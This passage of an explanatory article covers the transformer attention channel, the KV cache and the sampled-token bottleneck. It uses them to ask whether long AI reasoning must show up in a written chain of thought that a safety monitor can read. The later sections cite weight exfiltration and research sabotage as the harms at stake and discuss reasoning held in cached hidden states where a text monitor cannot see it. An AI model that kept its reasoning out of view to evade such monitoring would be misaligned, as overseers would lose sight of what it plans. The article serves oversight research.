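# Information flow across positions and the sampled-token bottleneck in autoregressive transformers

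## How a transformer moves information between tokens

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of them are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. An *autoregressive* transformer predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, a program adds that token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Results pass from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but they can move along the text only while also moving up the stack. A high layer's result at one token can therefore reach the low layers at the next token only by affecting which token the model writes.

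A transformer that ran an iterative search over many words would have to pass its intermediate results from word to word, and this restriction limits how it could do that. *Iterative search* means repeatedly proposing options, evaluating them and using the result to choose what to try next. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself runs a search for outputs that score well on some internal objective. The term refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, not to a small agent inside it. People in the dispute agree about the architecture but disagree about what follows from it.

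### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Transformers process text in small pieces called *tokens*. A token can be a whole word, but it is often part of one. In an example from the MIT course notes chapter *Transformers*, "talked" splits into "talk" and "ed". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, has a vocabulary of 128,000 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

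A token's *position* is its place in the sequence. At each position, the model starts with the token's *embedding*, a vector (a list of numbers) learned for that token during training. The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer first runs attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then a small feedforward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so some information about the original token can remain through the last layer.

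A *hidden state* is the vector at one position after one layer. The model runs the same stack of layers, with the same weights, at every position. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and each hidden state has 16,384 numbers, so the hidden states for a single token contain about two million numbers in total.

After the last layer, the language-model head turns the top hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers, ending in these probabilities, is a *forward pass*. The program then chooses one token, which is called *sampling*. Methods include greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most probable. Whichever method it uses, the program keeps only the chosen token and discards the rest of the distribution.

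### Attention and the KV cache

The notes from MIT explain attention as a loose dictionary lookup. Suppose a dictionary lists foods, with facts about each, and someone looks up "mexican", which has no entry. If the query and the entry names are all vectors, one can measure how close the query is to each name and return a blend of the facts that gives burritos a large weight and sushi a very small one.

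In a transformer, every position both asks and answers. From the vector at each position a layer makes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, using a separate learned matrix for each. To update position $t$, the layer takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at every position $i$ up to $t$. It divides these scores by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vectors, to keep the numbers manageable, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values under those weights:

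$$\alpha_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Each layer does this in parallel in many *heads*, each with its own matrices, so it can fetch different kinds of information at once. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads per layer.

The sum stops at position $t$. During generation, no later tokens exist yet. During training, the whole text is available, and a model with access to the next token could copy it instead of predicting it. The training program therefore sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

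Attention is the only part of a layer that takes in information from other positions, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. The keys and values available to each layer therefore determine what information can pass between tokens.

Later tokens never affect earlier positions, so the keys and values of an earlier position stay the same for the rest of the text. Programs that run language models therefore store them in the *KV cache*. Sebastian Raschka's web page *KV cache* has an example with the prompt "Time flies". The model first processes both prompt tokens and stores a key and a value for each at every attention layer, a stage called *prefill*. If the program then picks "fast", the next forward pass needs only that token as input. Each attention layer computes a query, key and value for "fast" and compares the query with the stored keys of "Time" and "flies" and with the key of "fast" itself.

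### The rule

Write $h_t^l$ for the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$, with $h_t^0$ for the embedding and $L$ for the number of layers. The rule is then

$$h_t^{l} = F_l\left(h_1^{l-1},\, h_2^{l-1},\, \dots,\, h_t^{l-1}\right)$$

where $F_l$ stands for everything that layer $l$ does. In words: the state at position $t$ after layer $l$ depends on the states after layer $l-1$ at positions up to $t$. Those states depend in turn on states one layer further down. Follow this to the bottom, and $h_t^l$ draws on every state $h_{t'}^{l'}$ with $t' \le t$ and $l' < l$, and on no others.

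Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, stated early on that a standard transformer can form a new state at layer $l$ only from past states at layers below $l$. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, express the same restriction as a set of reachable states, $\{(t', l') : t' < t,\ l' < l\}$. Their set omits the lower-layer states at position $t$ itself, which the formula above includes.

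People describe a layer as reading either *the same layer* or *the layer below* at earlier positions, and both descriptions are correct. Attention in layer 50 reads keys and values that layer 50's own matrices produced when the model processed the earlier tokens, but those matrices took the output of layer 49 as their input. The output of layer 50 at an earlier position also includes what layer 50 added, and a later token can first read it in layer 51.

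The top layer has no layer above it to turn its output into keys and values, so, as Wang and colleagues note, the cache never holds that output. This output is the most fully processed state at each position. It goes into the language-model head, and later positions cannot read it.

### The rule on a small grid

When a model with 3 layers processes a text of 4 tokens, its hidden states form a grid of 12 cells above a row of embeddings. Positions run from left to right and layers from bottom to top. We can use the cell at position 2, layer 2 as an example.

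| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | no link | can influence | can influence | can influence |
| Layer 2 | no link | **chosen cell** | no link | no link |
| Layer 1 | can read | can read | no link | no link |
| Embeddings | can read, via layer 1 | can read, via layer 1 | no link | no link |

The chosen cell takes input from layer 1 at positions 1 and 2, and through them from the embeddings of the first two tokens. It can influence layer 3 at positions 2, 3 and 4.

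Attention doesn't connect the chosen cell to the other six. The chosen cell can't read layers 2 and 3 at position 1 because they are too high, even though during generation the model finishes computing them before it starts on position 2. It can't influence layers 1 and 2 at positions 3 and 4 because they are too low, even though the model computes them later. Every path on the grid goes straight up, or up and to the right. (In a drawing that showed keys and values separately, the move to the right would happen inside a layer, between its input and its output, but the same cells would be connected.) The *attention channel* is the route by which later positions read the keys and values of earlier ones.

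One path does lead down, and it leaves the grid to do so. During generation the top state at position 2 gives a distribution over the vocabulary, the program samples a token from it, and the embedding of that token becomes the bottom of column 3. This is the *token channel*. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, set the two channels side by side. In the notation used here, with $p_i$ for the distribution and $x_{i+1}$ for the sampled token, they are:

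$$\text{attention channel:}\quad h_i^{l} \to h_j^{l+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

$$\text{token channel:}\quad h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

The chosen cell can still affect the four cells at the lower right, but only by changing which tokens the program samples. If its influence on layer 3 at position 2 changes the third token, that token enters at the bottom and can reach every cell in columns 3 and 4. The chosen cell also influences layer 3 at position 3, from which the program samples the fourth token, so it can change that token too. Each token's identity carries at most about 17 bits back to the lower layers.

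The token channel carries information from the top layer back to the bottom only while the model is generating text. When the model reads a prompt, the next token comes from the prompt, regardless of what the top layer predicted. In ordinary pretraining, it comes from the training text.

### Why the rule exists

The rule looks wasteful during generation. By the time the model starts on position 3, it has computed every layer at positions 1 and 2, and the early layers at position 3 could in principle use all of those results. They don't because of how the model is trained, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*.

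The post treats a transformer as a computer program with a function f that takes one word and its offset in the text (counting from 0) and returns the next word. For "Fido is a dog", f gets ("a", 2) and should return "dog". The word "a" is not enough to predict this, so f needs information from earlier in the text, such as the name Fido. It gets this from a memory divided into ordered blocks (memory_0, memory_1 and so on), with around 10 blocks in a small model and 100 or more in a very large one. Each block contains one cell per position. The function must use each block exactly once, in order, through a single instruction that writes to the cell for the current position and then reads the cells for all positions so far.

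These blocks are the keys and values. f writes to memory_0, the first layer's block, before it reads from any block. memory_0 therefore holds separate representations of "Fido", "is" and "a", each computed without information from the rest of the text. Later blocks contain the results of more computation, but f also reaches them later. In nostalgebraist's illustration, f reaches memory_4 after running 20% of its code and memory_16 after running 80%. The contents of memory_16 are more useful, but f has only the last fifth of its code in which to use them.

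The program can run in two different ways and give exactly the same results because the rule prevents f from reading memory_16 on its first line.

The model can compute the grid column by column, finishing all three layers at position 1, then all three at position 2, and so on, as it does during generation. It can also go row by row, computing layer 1 at all four positions at once, then layer 2, then layer 3. This requires the whole text in advance, which is available in training. Both orders work because each cell needs only cells from the row below, at its own position or further left, and both orders compute those first. If layer 1 at position 3 could also read layer 3 at position 2, column order would still work, but row order would not. The model would need part of the third row before it could finish the first.

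Computing the small grid row by row takes 3 stages instead of 12. Llama 3 was trained on text windows of 8,192 tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. With 126 layers, one such window takes 126 stages row by row, but over a million if each position must be finished before the next one starts. The processors that run neural networks are good at doing many calculations at once, so reducing the number of stages speeds up the computation nearly in proportion. Recurrent neural networks, the older architecture for text, have to process a text in order even in training, and nostalgebraist thinks this difference probably accounts for most or even all of transformers' advantage over them.

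Generation alone would not need the rule, because it proceeds one token at a time anyway. According to Wang and colleagues, the rule has no benefit at that stage. It still helps with reading a long prompt, since prefill can go row by row as training does. But the rule can't simply be removed from a trained model. Parallel training works because the network performs the same computation in training as in generation, and a network whose lower layers never received deep states in training has not learned to use them. Some researchers have built architectures that do feed deep states back, but they have had to find other ways to keep training efficient.

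### Two common mistakes

Later forward passes in a language model can use the intermediate activations of earlier tokens, as well as their text. Only information going from later layers back to earlier ones has to pass through tokens. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, explains this accurately in a passage that *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes. But the comparison before that explanation, which likens current models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down on paper, could wrongly suggest that a model keeps only the text after each token and starts afresh.

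The keys and values from every layer at every earlier position remain available. A program could delete them after each token and recompute them from the text, which nostalgebraist mentions as the slow alternative to caching. The recomputed keys and values would be the same, and the model would use them in the same way. Caching avoids repeated work, but the model has access to its earlier computation even without a cache.

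Wang and colleagues call results that the model does not write down "depth-frozen". A result from layer 40 stays readable in layer 41 for the rest of the text, and in higher layers as far as the higher states carry it along, but it can get below layer 41 only by going through a token. The model discards only the output of the top layer.

Each layer at a new position can read keys and values only from the same layer at earlier positions, although the cache holds those of every layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, layer 10 at the new position gets only the layer 10 keys and values. Those from layer 100 become available when the new token's computation reaches layer 100, with only 26 layers left above it. If a conclusion first formed in layer 100 at the previous token, the lower layers at the new token have to do without it, work it out again, or get it from the text.

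## What the rule means for a search that takes many steps

Each round of an iterative search starts from the previous round's result. In a transformer, that result appears at a higher layer than the one where its round began, and later positions can read it only at layers above that. The number of layers therefore limits how many rounds a model can run before it has to write something out as tokens. This limit can be found by counting layers, and all sides of the dispute accept it.

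### What makes a computation a search

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally and represents its objective explicitly. Useful behavior is not enough, since a bottle cap holds water in a bottle very well, but its designer did all the searching. A neural network may be similar, because training searches through possible weights and the resulting network may just apply good rules of thumb. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but chess and Go seem to need more. The best chess and Go programs in 2019 combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-coded tree search.

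Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to work out when it pays for a network to do its own searching. Each situation that the network meets receives this much optimization:

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

$P$ is the total optimization that training can apply, in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. $N$ is the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training uses $f(x)$ bits to find a network that can do $x$ bits of search when it runs, and divides the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits among the $N$ situations. If $N$ is large, each situation gets few of those bits, so search at run time is worthwhile. But the computation available when the network runs limits $x$. In a transformer, this limit depends partly on how many steps can run in sequence.

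Suppose a model is looking for a short delivery route. In each search step, it proposes a change to the current route, works out the new length, and keeps whichever route is shorter. Each proposal changes the route kept in the previous step, so a step can't begin until the previous one has finished.

### Twelve steps in eight layers

Suppose the model has 8 layers and each search step uses 2 of them. A forward pass then fits 4 steps, with step 1 in layers 1 and 2, step 2 in layers 3 and 4, and so on. The search needs 12 steps, and we assume no parallel shortcut exists.

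Suppose first that the model writes nothing about the search. Position 1 finishes step 2 in layer 4, and position 2 can read that result only from layer 5 upward. Position 2 can then run step 3 in layers 5 and 6 and step 4 in layers 7 and 8, which is as far as position 1 gets by itself. Position 3 could read the result of step 3 from layer 6 at position 2, but it would have to start in layer 7, which leaves room only for step 4. No later position can read the result of step 4, because it comes out of the top layer.

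The limit is the same wherever one position passes its result to another. Step 2 can't finish below layer 4 at any position, and step 4 can't finish below layer 8. Even with a thousand more positions, the search would stop at step 4, because step 5 would need layers 9 and 10, which the model doesn't have.

The extra positions can make the search broader. A thousand positions could each improve a different starting route in parallel. If comparing the results takes two layers, each route gets 3 steps and the last two layers pick the best. Some problems that look serial can be solved by parallel work of this kind, but by assumption this one can't.

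If the model is allowed to write, then after step 4 the program samples a token that describes the current route. (We assume for now that one token is enough.) The token's embedding enters at the bottom of the next position, where layers 1 and 2 can run step 5.

| Layers | Any position, nothing written | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | step 4 | step 4 | step 8 | step 12 |
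| 5–6 | step 3 | step 3 | step 7 | step 11 |
| 3–4 | step 2 | step 2 | step 6 | step 10 |
| 1–2 | step 1 | step 1 | step 5 | step 9 |
| Token written | nothing about the route | route after step 4 | route after step 8 | final route |

The model can complete the search by writing two intermediate results and then the answer. These three passes have 24 layers in total, the number needed for 12 steps of 2 layers each.

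A real route would probably take several tokens to write, say three. The pass that writes the first part has the full route only in layer 8, where the next position can't read it. But the next position can read the result of step 3 from layer 6, run step 4 again in its own top two layers, and write the second part. The position after that does the same for the third part. When the search resumes, attention in the lowest layers has to gather the three parts. The search now takes nine tokens instead of three, and the model still advances 4 steps for each route it writes.

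The same problem arises whenever a model has to keep something up to date as it reads. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write such an update as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$: the new state depends on the old state and the new input. In a transformer, each new state has to be computed in a higher layer than the last, until the layers run out. Their example is a conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model first gives advice for a river bank, but when the user asks whether Fred will find an ATM there, it answers that he very likely will. In their illustration, the "river bank" meaning is computed only in the sixth layer, so the first five layers at later words can't use it. Newer models make this mistake much less often, so the rule makes the mistake easier to make but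 not inevitable.

### The limit for any number of layers and tokens

Since every link in a chain of computation goes up one layer, a chain that passes through no sampled token has at most $L$ links in a model with $L$ layers, however many positions there are. Each sampled token lets the chain start again from the bottom. If $D$ is the length of the longest possible chain and $T$ is the number of sampled tokens, then

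$$D_{\text{unwritten}} \le L, \qquad D_{\text{written}} \le T \times L$$

$T$ counts the generated tokens, including the answer, and the pass that reads the end of the prompt produces the first of them. In the route example, $T$ is 3 and $L$ is 8. For the case where the intermediate steps are not written out, *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes transformers as "shallow-through-time" and says that deeper computation along the text has to come mainly from stacking more layers.

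Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, reach the same bound but count elementary operations instead of layers. This adds a small correction, because adding numbers from $n$ positions two at a time takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, so each attention layer gets slightly deeper as the text gets longer. A thousand tokens take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. These rounds only add numbers and give the model no extra layers in which to run search steps.

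Reading a prompt involves no sampling, so the model gets only $L$ layers of sequential computation. The 8-layer model can read a 10,000-token description of the delivery problem and still get no further than step 4. If the prompt gives the route after step 8, the model can continue from step 9, but it has not done the first eight steps itself.

$T \times L$ is an upper limit, and most text stays well below it. A token extends the search only if it depends on what the search has found so far. If the model would have written "the" regardless of what it found, that token carries no result back to the bottom layer. Filler tokens don't either, because they add positions without adding written results.

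Mathematical results support both parts of the count. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and vectors that grow slowly with the length of the input, can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can if it first writes $T$ intermediate tokens. They also trained models on tasks believed to be inherently serial, such as composing permutations and squaring a number repeatedly. The models needed very many layers or failed altogether without written steps, but succeeded with them once the number of layers passed a low threshold.

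The proofs that most such tasks resist parallel work rest on unproved conjectures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to one kind of search among these tasks, planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent has to choose a series of actions with uncertain results. If the usual conjectures hold, no low-depth circuit can solve this problem in general.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without relying on an unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of $L$ lookups, in which the result of each lookup determines which entry to read in the next table. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order and the query last, so the positions that hold a table have no information about which entry will be needed. A model with $L$ layers fails unless its size grows as a power of the prompt's length. A small model can succeed with $L+1$ layers,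 or with a single layer if it writes out $L$ steps. If positions could also attend to later text, a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ would be enough, so the difficulty comes partly from the one-way flow of information.

However, the theorem is about very long prompts. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, it applies only if the number of heads, the size of each head and the bits per number multiply to no more than about 1.06, and no real model is that small. The theorem proves that the limit exists, but we can't use it to predict how long a chain a particular model will manage.

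Experiments at realistic sizes have to fill this gap. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary eight-layer transformer had to track five objects while a sequence of instructions swapped them. On sequences eight times as long as those in training, it gave the right final order less than 1% of the time. Another eight-layer model, which passed a deep state from each token to the next, was right 97% of the time. Depth may not explain the whole difference, since the test also depends on how well a model generalizes to sequences longer than those in its training.

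### Writing, recomputing and preparing

A model that reaches the limit can write down its state, recompute it at each position, or prepare results early for later positions to use.

Writing is the only option that lengthens the search. It uses tokens, and the model has to put its state into a form that tokens can express. Mozer and colleagues call writing a "cop out" for things that people work out without deliberate thought, such as which kind of bank a sentence means.

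Recomputing means running the same short search again at every new position. Mozer and colleagues tried a guessing game on Gemini 3 (Fast) that shows when this can be enough. The user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". The model doesn't have to settle on a number, because it can work out from its earlier answers which numbers are still possible and reply accordingly. Gemini still contradicted itself, answering "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. In the route example, recomputing gets the model to step 4 each time but no further, though new text can change the results.

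Preparing early means that a position computes something it doesn't need itself. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a small task in which this helps. Each position receives a number $x_n$ and a random switch. If the switch is off, the model should simply return $x_n$. If it is on, the model should return

$$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$$

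A model with two layers can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in layer 1 at every position, even though the result isn't needed there. Layer 2 at a later position then only has to read ten sines and add them up. Otherwise, it would have to read ten raw numbers and compute all the sines at once, which is much harder for a single layer. Transformers with ordinary training did learn to compute the sines early. This saves the later position a lot of work, but the model still has only two layers to run in sequence.

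So only writing produces a search that continues over many tokens. Recomputing repeats a short search, and preparing spreads the parts of a short search over several positions. A short search still counts as a search, since the definition from Hubinger and colleagues sets no minimum number of steps. The rule therefore allows a mesa-optimizer that does all its searching within one forward pass, but it excludes an unwritten search that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform.

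That may leave room for many steps. If each step takes two layers, the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B could fit 63 steps. But the two-layer figure comes from the example, and a real search step could need many more layers.

In the LessWrong dialogue *goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, habryka argued that most kinds of search are recurrent, and that it is easy to picture one running over a full completion (the whole text that a model writes in reply) but hard to picture one inside a single forward pass. dxu answered with AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. In one pass, its network gives only probabilities for the next move, but it learned to match the results of an actual tree search, so dxu expected it to do some looking ahead internally. The network may instead have learned to give the answer that a long search would have found without running that search, so a good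 answer from a single pass is weak evidence of a search inside it.

Part of a written search's state lies outside the network, so whether the search is internal to the system depends on what the system includes. If the system includes the text and the program that samples tokens, the search is internal. If the system is the network alone, each pass runs only one stretch of a search that continues outside it. The 2019 definition doesn't specify which of these systems is meant.

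Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to make learned search more likely, because an algorithm that can save its intermediate results has more time to finish. They were thinking of recurrent networks. In a transformer, the KV cache saves intermediate results, but the extra time for search comes from sampled tokens, not from the cache.

### What training can shape

Training changes a network by computing gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the *loss*, the measure of how badly the network predicts. In pretraining, every position has its own loss $\ell_j$ for predicting the next token. All positions share the same weights, but Wu and colleagues treat each position $i$ as having its own copy $\theta_i$, which lets them divide up the gradient:

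$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train a position to predict its own next token, and the terms with $j > i$ train it to produce results that help with later predictions. The gradients from the $j > i$ terms flow back through the attention channel, so they reach exactly the states that later positions can read. In the example, the output of layer 8 gets no gradient from these terms because no later position reads it.

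Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that training constantly adjusts the middle of a transformer to be more useful to later passes. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to prepare results early, but not to perform a search of more than $L$ layers without writing out intermediate steps, because the model has no such computation for training to improve.

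The token channel gets no comparable training at this stage, because the training text supplies every next token regardless of what the model predicts. If people rarely write down the current route at some point in a search, predicting it there would only raise the loss, even if writing it down would make the final answer much easier to find.

Imitation can still teach a model to search in writing if the training text contains the steps. If the text gives the route after step 4, after step 8 and at the end, the model can learn each stretch of four steps separately. But the people who wrote the text recorded the results that suited them, which may not be the ones a model with 8 layers needs.

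habryka gives an example of this difference. A model with a short context window, the stretch of text that it can read at once, would do well to repeat the main parts of a problem regularly so that they stay in view. A model that imitates people will do this only as far as people do. Yet a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it, habryka guessed.

When a model generates its own text, sampling blocks the gradient, because a very small change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen token unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues point out that in both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), no gradient passes from the input of one forward pass to the output of the previous one.

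Reinforcement learning has another way to train the choice of tokens. The model writes many complete texts, and a program gives each one a reward $R$, for instance for a correct answer. Training then makes the tokens in well-rewarded texts more likely. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, describe the general method, known as the score-function estimator or REINFORCE. For a language model, it becomes

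$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\right]$$

The formula needs the reward and the probability of each token, but no gradient through the token. If writing down a good route after step 4 tends to lead to a better final route, texts that contain one tend to receive more reward, and the model becomes more likely to write one. A reward can therefore train the loop through the tokens. It also trains the attention channel, since the probability of each token depends on results that earlier positions stored in the cache.

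The signal is rough, however, because a reward at the end is one number for a whole text. It doesn't show which token caused a bad result or what should have replaced it, whereas a gradient through the attention channel shows which direction to change each number in an earlier state. Schulman and colleagues note that the score-function method tends to give noisier gradient estimates than direct differentiation, where both are possible.

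Even so, searching in written steps appears to work. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model by reinforcement learning without human examples of reasoning, and the model began to check its work and change strategy in writing. These behaviors correspond to the evaluation and update steps of a search.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) compares models trained with reinforcement learning to models trained on example answers. Both kinds wrote phrases like "Let me recheck", but only the models trained with reinforcement learning corrected wrong answers and kept right ones. The paper attributes the difference to how the two training objectives update the part of the model that controls whether it keeps an answer. This may understate what models can learn by imitation, since DeepSeek-AI used the reasoning patterns of its large models to improve smaller ones.

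## Two views on whether long reasoning must be written in tokens

In the eight-layer example, the model had to write down two intermediate routes before it could finish a 12-step search. Some AI safety researchers generalize from this example and hold that sufficiently long reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, so a long internal search would leave a written trace. Others think the written tokens are only a small part of what passes from one position to the next, because later positions can also read a much larger store of cached results.

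### The case for a written trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the first case as part of a safety proposal. An automated monitor would read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Their reason to expect such signs rests on four premises:

1. The most severe harms, such as a model sabotaging research or smuggling out a copy of its own weights, take sophisticated planning.
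2. Planning takes working memory, a place to keep intermediate results so that further reasoning can use them.
3. In a transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to use the chain of thought as this memory, because no other route leads from later layers back to earlier ones.
4. By default, people can understand what the model writes there. Pretraining on human text gives models a strong habit of using words the way people do.

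Korbak and colleagues combine the last two premises into the *externalized reasoning property*, which they limit to "sufficiently difficult tasks". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak explained that these are tasks a model couldn't complete without a chain of thought. By definition, then, the model has to write something to complete them. This leaves open which tasks are that difficult and whether they include the dangerous ones.

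The limit also affects how to interpret the evidence against monitoring. Researchers have often found that a chain of thought leaves out what drove an answer. Korbak thinks people overstate this problem because many experiments used tasks that the models could do without writing anything, where the text can have no effect on the answer. A model may still tend to reason in writing on easier tasks, but the architecture doesn't force it to, and Korbak and colleagues treat this tendency as a weaker basis for monitoring than necessity.

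### What one forward pass can compute

The mathematical support for the third premise comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the logic circuits that can solve them. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must run in sequence. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, whatever the input length. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, and each gate can take any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

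A forward pass resembles a constant-depth circuit because a longer prompt makes the computation wider but doesn't add layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass stays inside TC0 if the number of bits used for each number in the model grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them in this class.

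The standard example of a problem believed to be outside TC0 is tracking five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. Each rearrangement is one of the 120 permutations of five objects, which form the group S5, and the task is to combine a long list of them into one. This problem is among the hardest in NC1, a class whose circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1. Complexity theorists widely believe that they can't, but this has not been proved.

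Li and colleagues avoid relying on the conjecture by studying models that use a fixed number of bits for each number and round after every addition, as real models do. They prove that one pass of such a model can be computed by circuits in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. Circuits in AC0 provably can't combine long lists of S5 permutations, or even tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

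### How many written steps it takes

Writing lifts the limit because each written token re-enters the model at the bottom layer. In the construction by Li and colleagues, each new token is the output of one logic gate. The position encoding, which marks the model's place in the sequence, also specifies the next gate and the two earlier results it needs. Attention fetches those two values and the feedforward network combines them. Every gate uses the same few layers, so the circuit can have any depth.

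Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from a given number of written steps when the input has $n$ tokens. About $\log n$ steps add little because, as the proof by Li and colleagues shows, a chain that short has so few possible contents that a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one that fits. With an input of 1,000 tokens, a 10-bit chain has only 1,024 possible contents, while a 1,000-bit chain has $2^{1000}$.

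About $n$ steps are enough to track the five cups, or to run any other machine with a fixed number of states. About $n^2$ steps are enough to find out whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. If the number of steps can be any power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

| Claim about long inputs | Status |
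|---|---|
| One pass stays inside TC0 if precision grows logarithmically | proved |
| One pass with fixed precision can't combine S5 permutations | proved |
| One pass with logarithmic precision can't combine them either | holds if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| About $n$ written steps are enough to combine them | proved |
| A polynomial number of written steps gives exactly P | proved for an idealized transformer |

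The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealized form of attention and a slightly changed normalization.

### When a hundred steps fit in eight layers

Some tasks look serial but aren't. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on several groups, three of which have 60 elements each. In one of the three, combining elements amounts to adding numbers on a clock with 60 hours. A person might update the total after each number, but a model can add up all the numbers at once and take the remainder. Another, A5, consists of the permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For A5, no circuit of fixed depth does better than guessing on long inputs. (This must also depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, because otherwise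 such a circuit could solve A5 exactly.)

Models that wrote down the running result after each permutation solved A5 perfectly for lists of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate expected by chance. Models that had learned to answer without writing intermediate results could track about 8 permutations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

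Eight layers can't combine 110 permutations one after another. But because permutations can be grouped, the model can combine neighboring ones in parallel, then combine the results, and so on. Even joining them in pairs would reduce 256 permutations to one in eight rounds. The route search in the earlier example was assumed to have no such shortcut.

Training doesn't always find a shortcut that exists. He and colleagues saw this with the third group of 60 elements, for which a circuit of fixed depth can give perfect answers. Without a chain, their models got only a quarter of the long lists right, the score one would get by working out the part of the answer that takes only counting and guessing the rest.

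Under the first view, the length of a search must therefore mean the number of steps left after the model has used every shortcut it has learned. A plan that a person would describe in a hundred steps might need only eight layers. Conversely, a model may have to write out steps that a better-trained model of the same size could do in parallel.

### The case for the hidden state

The second view starts from what a later position can read. The last token's identity gives it at most about 17 bits. Through attention, it can also read keys and values from every layer at every earlier position. Suppose a model has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads in each. (Several attention heads often share one set of keys and values, so this number can be lower than the number of heads.) Each key or value is a vector of 128 numbers, stored in 16 bits apiece. For every position, the cache then holds

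$$32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 16 = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ bits}$$

where the 2 is for one key and one value. This is roughly 60,000 times the capacity of a token. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the text contains at most 17,000 bits and the cache about a billion.

A sampled token may reflect very little of what the model has computed. While writing "the", a model could compute which theorem to use three sentences later. That result can stay in the cache, where higher layers at later positions can read it.

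*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues on similar grounds that researchers studying reasoning should look at hidden states by default. Evidence from inside models suggests that an answer can be settled in hidden states that the model's text reflects only partly or not at all. On this view, the chain of thought is one output of the reasoning and may be a poor guide to the rest of it.

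### Does a model start afresh at every token?

The two sides often disagree online about whether a model starts afresh with every token. In one forum exchange, a writer claimed that a language model loses its working memory each time and that the KV cache is just an optimization. Others objected that higher layers at later tokens can still read results computed at earlier tokens.

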